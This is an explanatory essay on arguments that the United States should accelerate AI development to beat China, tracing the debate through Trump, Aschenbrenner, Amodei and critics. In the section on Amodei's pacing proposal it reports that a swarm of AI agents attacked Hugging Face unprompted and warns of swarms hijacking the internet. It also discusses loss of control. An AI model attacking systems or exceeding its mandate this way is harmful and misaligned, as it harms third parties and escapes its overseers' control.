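# Rival-threat arguments for accelerating domestic AI development

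## What the argument says and where it came from

A rival-threat argument is the claim that a state should speed up its own development of artificial intelligence (AI) because a rival's lead would be dangerous. US President Donald Trump gave a short version on 13 September 2026, when a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Any state could make this argument about any rival, but the United States and China are the main case because nearly all the literature concerns them, and most of it is about what the US government should do.

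### The six premises

Trump's sentence skips most of the steps. Written out for a home state and its rival, they are:

1. The rival is trying to lead in powerful AI.
2. The rival's political values would make its lead harmful.
3. A lead in powerful AI gives lasting power.
4. The home state would use that power better than the rival would.
5. Slowing down would lose the lead.
6. The safety cost of speed is smaller than the cost of losing.

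So the home state should speed up. This conclusion depends on all six premises. If the rival is not trying to lead, or its lead would be harmless or short-lived, the home state has no reason to fear coming second. If the home state would abuse the power, winning would replace one danger with another. If it could slow down and still stay ahead, the rival gives it no reason to speed up. And if speeding up is more dangerous than the rival's lead, it should not speed up.

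Other writers divide the argument differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, break the view they oppose into four assumptions: that very powerful AI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it can dominate everyone else, that a nation's security therefore depends on who gets it, and that some other actor is racing or soon will be. Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, also lists four theses, and complains that people usually argue over the last one (the United States should race even if China reacts) and leave the other three unexamined. Neither list has separate entries for the downsides of slowing down and the downsides of moving fast.

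Whether Premise 1 is true depends on which technology it refers to. *Frontier AI* is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Some definitions are stricter, such as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's, which requires AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Superintelligence* would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. This last term has recently become less clear because the Trump administration now prefers "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026).

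A government can want the best frontier models or the biggest AI industry without planning to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, premise 1 may hold for frontier AI but fail, for now, for superintelligence, which is the technology that makes losing so frightening.

Premise 3 makes the argument frightening, and it has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, the winner gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a *decisive strategic advantage*, an edge big enough for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the reasoning as follows. AGI could automate most or all work. Large groups of AGI systems working together would speed up the economy and scientific research, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would turn into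 military superiority. AGI could also automate AI research, so each generation of systems might help to build a better one, faster each time. Writers call this an "intelligence explosion", and if it happened, a small head start at the right moment could decide the race permanently.

The weak form is closer to ordinary economic rivalry. According to the White House's page on its *AI Action Plan*, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. These advantages are worth having, but a country that came second could still catch up later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to call such a contest a race because it has no finish line, and they remark that there is likewise no GDP race.

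The argument also depends on timing, because nobody has a reason to hurry today if a machine could not dominate the world until 2090. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier quickly in recent years. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Mateusz distinguishes whether such a technology is possible in principle from whether the United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment, two questions that advocates tend to merge.

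Premises 2 and 4 both concern values and are easy to confuse. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was addressing premise 2 when he wrote that China views AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control". The common fear is that an authoritarian state with lasting dominance would spread human-rights abuses and abolish free elections in other countries as well as its own. Premise 4 is about the home state, and it does not follow from premise 2, because a government may be much better than its rival in ordinary times and still misuse a power that nobody else can check.

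An advocate who cares only about national self-interest can use weaker premises. They need only assume that any hostile state with a decisive advantage would threaten the nation and, for premise 4, that holding such power is better than living under someone else's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum target this version because its premises are weaker. But many public advocates appeal to democracy, freedom and the world's future, and they need the original, stronger premise 4.

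Premise 5 depends on the size of the American lead, which looks very different depending on how it is measured. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well on a wide range of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, but the United States has roughly 16 times as much *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI models. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had the first measure in mind when he put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". His conclusion assumes that China would keep up its speed if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that assumption, arguing that Chinese laboratories move as fast as they do partly by following American ones.

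The last part of the argument concerns the dangers of speed. The gravest is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them any longer. Rendall and colleagues count it as the one new danger in a race, alongside two familiar from earlier arms races, being overtaken and stumbling into war. Many advocates of racing accept that the risk is real, but their argument holds only if it is smaller than the risk of losing or if haste adds little to it. In their favour, research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, may depend on advanced models, both as objects of study and as research assistants. If so, slowing the development of models would also slow the safety work.

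Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the advocates' reasoning as a small game with made-up scores. If neither state races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each state therefore scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which depends only on the order of the scores.

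Premise 6 justifies ranking the outcome scored 2 above the outcome scored 0. Someone who expects a two-sided race to end in loss of control will rank such a race last, and then racing is no longer the better response to a rival who races. An advocate can answer that a rival racing alone might lose control as well, so the 0 must also be lowered. How far each number should move depends on the technology and can't be worked out from the game.

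### Accepting the threat, disagreeing about speed

Premises 1 to 4 amount to the claim that losing would be very bad. Only premises 5 and 6 connect that claim with going faster, so two people can accept the first four and still want opposite policies.

Sometimes the same person warns about a rival and calls for slowing down. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On 12 September 2026 he said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He could hold both views consistently by accepting the first four premises and believing that the American lead is long enough to give up some of it for *pacing*, which means deliberately running frontier development below its maximum speed.

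*Export controls*, government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to a rival, are another way to act on the fear without speeding up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a racing state as having two priorities, to avoid anything that slows its own developers and to slow its competitor's. A state can pursue the second without the first. It can also try to stay ahead in technology generally. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this the dominant view in American politics and argue that it need not include a race to superintelligence.

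### From 2017 to 2026

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, have some of its technologies lead the world by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The drafters also admitted to gaps in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development.

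They also wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security, so China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". This is a rival-threat argument from China's side, based only on competition and not on its rivals' political values.

The American warnings followed within months. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told a security conference that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030, according to AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*. The 2025 forecast was wrong, at least for frontier models. Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 with Schmidt as its chair. When the commission published its final report on 1 March 2021, CNAS's *A Solid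 Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* welcomed it the same day as the start of a much-needed national technology strategy.

*Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, by Schmidt and Work, opened that report and already contained several of the six premises. They took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States as AI leader within a decade, and they called the contest "also a values competition", pointing to surveillance and repression inside China. They asked mostly for money, talent and chip factories, including $40 billion for federal AI research. In October 2022 the Biden administration added broad export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

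Mateusz observes that people had talked of an AI race for years without making clear whether they meant world domination or "just another economic competition", and he dates the change to 2024. Two widely read essays that year, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Amodei, argued that powerful AI could give its first owner a decisive military advantage. On 19 November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The change probably came earlier inside government. Transformer reports that key members of the Biden administration grew concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and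 that the idea of a decisive strategic advantage became popular in Washington policy circles.

The argument carried over to the new administration when Trump took office in January 2025. That month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. In February, Axios (2025) found "a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China" and little wish in the White House or Congress to regulate the industry. AI companies had been urging Washington for years to treat AI as a race. On 23 July the administration published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarises the plan as treating dominance in AI as foundational to national security.

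By late summer 2026 the public dispute was about speed. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. Trump responded in Ireland the next day. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but also wanted the United States to keep its edge over China, which he called a national security threat. On 19 November Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen, China, that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

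## The case for winning at full speed

Some advocates of racing accept all six premises and conclude that the main danger is delay. They think a law or a pause that slows American AI companies would do more harm than a system built in haste. *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column by Thiessen (2026), quotes a short version of the argument that Chris Brose, the president of the defence technology company Anduril, gave in a podcast interview. With missing steps added from other advocates, the argument has four parts. First, AI determines which countries are powerful. Second, AI helps to build better AI, so a country that loses the lead can never regain it. Third, China will not stop. Fourth, it follows that if the United States holds back, it only transfers power to China.

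### The four steps

American intelligence agencies already accept something like the argument's first step. Their annual threat assessment of March 2026 ranked AI, alongside quantum computing, as a central driver of power, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, explained one way AI could give a country power in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025. AI can automate both the defence of software and attacks on it. A country that automates this work first can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them and plant weaknesses in its opponents' systems as a deterrent. China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries, an Atlantic Council analyst told VOA.

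How much power is at stake is less clear. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said. Svab (2026), who reports the remark in *Is America Winning The AI Race?*, consulted ten defence and cybersecurity experts. Most of them thought the situation less apocalyptic than that but still serious. (At least two of the ten work for companies that sell AI products.)

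The second step makes the argument urgent. During the Cold War, if the Soviet Union pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles, the United States could catch up by building missiles faster. Brose thinks self-improving AI would rule this out, because the leader's models would improve faster than its rivals'. With such a technology, he said, "if you've fallen behind, it's impossible for you to ever catch up".

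Brose's claim depends on progress accelerating, as a made-up example shows. Suppose two countries follow the same path one year apart. If progress is steady and the capability of their models doubles every year, the leader's models are always twice as good as the follower's, and a follower who copied well could shrink that advantage. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same one-year gap contains twelve doublings, and the leader's models are 4,096 times as good. The figures are only illustrative, because nobody can precisely measure whether one model is "twice as good" as another.

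For the third step, advocates point to China's ambitions. The threat assessment concluded that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. A Hudson Institute essay argues that China pressed on with its plans while American activists called for a moratorium on AI research, and that hopes of restraining it through international standards bodies had come to look illusory. Trump says that Xi Jinping, China's leader, is "all-in" on the technology and that "China has no guardrails".

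Trump's second claim is wrong as stated. *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (The Conversation, 2026) notes that China imposed its first major set of AI regulations in 2021. Trump gave a better version of the claim in a September interview with Fox News, when he said that "President Xi is the guardrail" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*). If Xi can lift China's rules whenever he likes, Americans can't count on them to last. That is a reason to distrust unverified Chinese restraint, but it doesn't show that China would refuse to slow down if the United States did.

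Politicians usually state the argument's conclusion without the steps before it. WBOI's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that House Speaker Johnson opposed a moratorium in September 2026 and said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", referring to the People's Republic of China. Andreessen argued in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance of it.

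These advocates disagree about how to handle the safety risks of moving fast. Brose wants the United States to be "as careful about it as humanly possible" without slowing down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accepts a trade-off. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him writing about military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is premise 6 almost word for word, and it is a stronger position than denying the danger because it could still hold if the danger turned out to be real. But it requires him to compare two risks that nobody knows how to measure.

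When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, told them to "go ahead" and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. This fits poorly with his earlier view that every month counts, because a voluntary slowdown by all the leading American laboratories would give China as much time as one ordered by Congress.

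### Trump from September to November 2026

Trump's version became more permissive over the autumn. On 14 September, the day after his remarks in Ireland, he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That month he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and said of the fear that AI would take over the world, "The whole thing is a hoax" (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* describes the call).

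Trump made the argument at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026). RedState's *Trump* (2026) has a longer extract, in which he said of domestic policy, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He added that the Department of Justice would watch the industry and step in if necessary.

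Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of early November. In a CBS interview recorded that Friday and broadcast on 8 November, he was asked about working with Democrats on AI safety. He said, "I don't mind guardrails", but refused rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He still thought the builders of AI exaggerated the risk and still preferred to manage it through the Justice Department. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) reports his claim that officials there had told the head of a large AI company to "get ready to go to jail".

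The CBS answer allows much more regulation than the September post did, because it rules out only measures that would make the United States lose first place. In the same interview Trump put China a year behind. By his own figure, a safety test that delayed American models by a month or two would leave the country comfortably ahead, and the dispute would be about how much each rule would reduce that lead. It is unclear whether he will apply this test. Lautier concludes in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump tolerates only guardrails that nobody has written yet, noting that in December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

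### Three different races

When advocates say the United States must win, they may mean that it must have the stronger military, the larger share of the world market, or the first superintelligence. These goals lead to different policies, some of which conflict.

Military capability depends on what the armed forces can actually use. When Hegseth says of the race for it that "speed wins", the speed in question is mostly the speed of adoption. The Cipher Brief argues that a few months' lead in models is close to meaningless on the battlefield, since armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the outlet that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, connects them to command systems and has better operational data. Danzig similarly complains that the Pentagon has had enough wake-up calls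 about AI and now needs "to get out of bed".

The military race is a reason to buy and install AI quickly, train people to use it, and repair vulnerable software. It is a much weaker reason to exempt commercial laboratories from safety rules, because a two-month delay to the next frontier model hardly matters to an army that will need years to start using it.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly about market share and standards. It sets out more than 90 policy actions on innovation, infrastructure and international leadership, according to Fox News' *We could win the AI war*. Arbel and Tokson say its aims include removing barriers to innovation, cutting "red tape" and revising federal safety frameworks to take out references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The goal of gaining market share and setting standards leads fairly naturally to light regulation,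 cheap electricity, new data centres, help for American companies selling abroad and a single national rulebook. Supporters of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation ran advertisements saying that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

If the goal is superintelligence, the natural policy is a state project. A government that took this race seriously would concentrate money and compute on the project, guard its models against theft and deny its rival advanced chips. The closest example is the U.S.-China commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program." The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, has also been compared to the Manhattan Project, but it combines government supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research in general, which a country could do without trying to build AGI.

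The goals can conflict sharply over chip sales. Despite its export controls, the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 processors to China under licence. Someone who wants American companies to dominate the world market can defend those sales because they win business, but someone who expects the first superintelligence to settle the world's future would object that the chips help China build it.

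Advocates often use the fear of losing the race to superintelligence to justify policies meant for the competition for market share. Trump has made this easier by calling AI "super intelligence," so "whoever wins super intelligence, wins" can now refer to a chatbot business. But a state law about AI in hiring, for example, has almost no bearing on which country first builds a machine that can outthink everyone. Opponents can argue that such a law is costly or badly drafted, though the risk of permanent Chinese domination is not a reason to strike it down.

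### Can anyone win a race without a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors writing in Lawfare, think it is a mistake to call the AI contest a race. The White House compares it with the space race, which ended when Americans walked on the Moon. AI has no comparable event. One side gains a capability, the other copies it, and both carry on. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Once o1 had shown that the idea worked, rivals knew where to put their effort.

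They argue that a country could win such a contest permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. If American leaders intend any of these things, they should tell the public. If they don't, a lead in AI is worth having, like a lead in any other important industry, but governments should weigh it against its downsides, as they do with medicines and cars.

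Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last, such as those in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for printing the finest chips, which have survived for decades. They attribute these leads to huge factories and to skills that people learn only on the job, whereas ideas about AI spread through papers and through researchers changing employers. An advocate could answer that frontier AI also depends on chip factories, and that America's largest advantage is in compute.

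Danzig offers another reply, calling the first mover's advantage in cybersecurity "significant but perishable". Such a lead can still have permanent benefits. A country that finds the flaws in its power grid six months before an attacker could find them has time to fix them, and the repairs still protect it after the attacker catches up. I find no fault in this reasoning, but it mostly supports using AI early for defence.

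The advocates' best reply, which draws on Brose, is that even a race with no finish line can have a point after which the follower can't recover. Arbel and Tokson anticipate this and doubt that AI self-improvement would compound quickly enough to create such a point. They say that returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and that each further gain from scaling up AI takes a multiple of the previous resources. Progress would also run into shortages of hardware and electricity, where American laboratories may not have the advantage. They add that a competitor would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves.

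Their last point is weaker than the others. A follower on the same path stays the same distance behind unless it copies the leader or the leader slows down. Meanwhile, the leader might do something irreversible, which is the fear behind the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. So Brose's reply works if self-improvement accelerates sharply and the leader can use the gap before it closes. Neither condition is absurd, but both concern the race for superintelligence and give no reason to hurry in the race for market share.

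### Alexandr Wang's change of emphasis

Rapid self-improvement also makes loss of control most likely, and Alexandr Wang has publicly stressed each danger in turn. In January 2025, when he ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, he published an advertisement titled "America Must Win the AI War". He joined Meta later that year and became its chief AI officer. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Two days later, Wang published an essay titled "Superintelligence is Arriving".

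Wang reasoned that AI could soon do AI research itself because the research is "much less intellectually demanding" than that proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He expected it to become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself, Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports. Brose expects much the same and worries that China will get there first, while Wang's essay is about whether anyone could stay in charge. Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or a system a thousand times smarter than they are.

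He also criticised the "lazy thinking" in his industry that treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. The case for full speed depends heavily on that assumption of inevitability. If somebody is bound to build superintelligence, the only question is who, and a country that abstains lets a rival win. Otherwise, governments and companies can also try to ensure that nobody builds it before they know how to control it.

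Wang did not ask for a ban. In a follow-up post, he said Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta, to devote most of their compute to customers rather than recursive self-improvement, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Wang wanted the industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted the essay and demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang could have written all this without changing his mind about China, since he could want the United States to stay ahead and still ask the leading companies to hold back from the most dangerous step.

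## The case for a democratic lead that buys time for safety

Some people want the United States to stay ahead of China partly because a lead would give it time. They expect the last stage before superintelligence to need slow, careful work, and they think a country can take the time for that work without losing the race only if its rival is well behind. They accept the first four premises of the rival-threat argument as firmly as the advocates of full speed do, but they don't accept premise 6, because they think the safety risks of speed could become enormous near the end of the race.

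### Aschenbrenner's healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his version in June 2024 as *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He begins with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, then the world's fourth-largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligent systems to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even let the leader find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

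He thought China could still win such a race, although its models in 2024 at best matched those of second-tier American laboratories. China builds power stations much faster than the United States does, and its spies could steal algorithms or finished models from badly guarded American laboratories. His most urgent demand was therefore tighter laboratory security.

Aschenbrenner fears that a Chinese victory would be permanent, because a dictator with obedient robot soldiers, robot police and near-perfect lie detectors would not have to worry about the coups and uprisings that threatened past dictators. He says his worry is not just that "our values are better". He doesn't know which values are right, and he supports democracy because it allows people to experiment and correct their mistakes. This is a better argument than national pride, but it counts equally against an American government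 that made itself permanent. He partly concedes this when he writes that anyone with such power would find it hard not to use it, and that he hopes the wisdom of the Constitution's framers will prevail.

Aschenbrenner argues that a long enough lead would give developers time for safety during the intelligence explosion. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that superhuman systems can be trusted, so developers might have to stop for six months in the middle of the explosion, or move much of their compute from building stronger models to alignment research. With a two-month lead, fear of China would stop them from doing either. With what he calls a "healthy lead", for example two years, they could use part of it to pause or to do alignment research.

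He considers an early treaty with China "fanciful". Any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see that a few months' lead might be decisive, and would be tempted to cheat. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were more stable because both superpowers kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. Holding back superintelligence would be more like abolishing nuclear weapons, after which a small secret programme could threaten everyone.

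Negotiation therefore begins only once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries that gave up the bomb received help with nuclear power.

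### Amodei's coalition and his turn to pacing

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, proposed a similar strategy with more partners. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by denying its adversaries advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It would use that advantage to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it (the carrot). As more countries joined, holding out would become less attractive, until even the coalition's adversaries were better off accepting the offer. The physicist Max Tegmark soon objected that a race of this kind would end with nobody in control.

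Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate, and there would be "no options". He favoured export controls as a way to stay ahead without accelerating.

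In January 2026, Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers humanity must survive to reach a world with powerful AI. He argued that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that Amodei at the time considered slowing or stopping AI fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue regardless. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

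By September, Amodei wanted AI itself to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

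His plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

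Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He considers today's models good research subjects, and thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment.

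He combined this with a harder line on China. He backed export controls, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic had complained of distillation in February, when it accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

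These arguments don't settle what democracies should do if China refuses to slow down, which Amodei told CBS was the "toughest dilemma" (Infobae, *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el "dilema más difícil"*, 2026). His provisional answer in the September essay, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, is that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because beyond that point those projects could pull ahead.

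Amodei's position changed less than the headlines suggested. He had already told ChinaTalk that some of a lead could be used for safety. By September he thought the danger was close enough to start using it that way. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build it first.

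### When should the lead be spent?

Advocates of full speed want the largest lead they can get and have no plan to give any of it up. Aschenbrenner and Amodei also want a lead, but they would later give up part of it to allow time for safety work. Until the first delay, the two policies may be hard to tell apart, especially from Beijing. The second position therefore needs a rule for what triggers a delay, how long the delay lasts and how much of the lead must remain afterwards.

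Both men have suggested spending about six months of a two-year lead, but the example doesn't establish a general rule. It could mean that a leader may spend a quarter of its lead, or that it must always keep 18 months in reserve. With a 12-month lead, the first rule would allow a three-month delay and the second would allow none. Aschenbrenner says developers may need to slow down at "some critical moments", but he doesn't say how anyone would recognise such a moment or who would decide that it had come.

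Amodei's September limit is the maximum amount of their lead that democracies could use for safety. A country that used that much would be level with China, a position he told ChinaTalk leaves no options. The sensible amount must therefore be smaller, but he gives no figure for how much of the lead to keep.

The extra year or two he wants is also hard to reconcile with his own estimate of the American lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his November estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right about the lead, the United States can't gain that extra time unless its lead grows or China slows down as well.

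Export controls are meant to widen the lead. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It says a lead that large by 2028 would be enormously advantageous and would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. But Amodei's warning about a swarm that could seize the internet points to some time between March and September 2027, so the danger might arrive before the extra lead that was meant to provide time to address it.

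The nearest thing to a rule is in his November proposals for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes two that matter here. Companies would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Authorities could also block the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities. (Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait of its own.)

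These proposals improve on the earlier essays by specifying what would trigger a delay and how long it could last. But both depend on what the model can do, and neither mentions how far behind China is. Suppose an American model fails its safety standard while a Chinese laboratory is one month behind. The proposed law would make the company wait, and the September ceiling would allow it only a month. Repeated waits could also add up. If each lasted the full 90 days and China never waited, four would use up a 12-month lead. The time lost would probably be less, since the rule restricts one use of a new model and doesn't stop other work.

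Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to the objection about China. Amodei argues that there are other ways to restrain China, that the worry has to be balanced against the need for safety, and that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. To restrain China, he wants Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this. The argument may well be right about today's modest delays, but how to balance the worry about China against safety has to be judged case by case.

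A defender could fairly reply that nobody can write the rule in advance, because nobody knows which systems will turn out to be dangerous or where China will be at the time. That makes the choice of who decides very important. There will always be a reason to save the lead for a worse danger later, and a company or government under competitive pressure will find that reason attractive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, worries instead about the officials who would be able to shut AI off. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning those officials, Freedom Bunker reports.

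Other critics think the proposed law would use far too little of the lead for safety. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic would stop altogether if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely, but he does not say there what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

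### What happens after the lead is won?

Mateusz, at Convergence Analysis, objects that the strategy has no stated endgame. A lead is temporary. Eventually the leader builds something decisive and then has to deal with a nuclear-armed rival it has left behind.

The objection is a little too strong as a description of these essays. Aschenbrenner wants the race to end in the deal with China, and Amodei in 2024 wanted a coalition that keeps growing until its adversaries prefer to join. Both say what they would offer, but neither explains well what happens if China refuses or why China should trust the offer. In Aschenbrenner's version, the United States promises not to interfere in China's affairs just as it becomes strong enough to break that promise safely.

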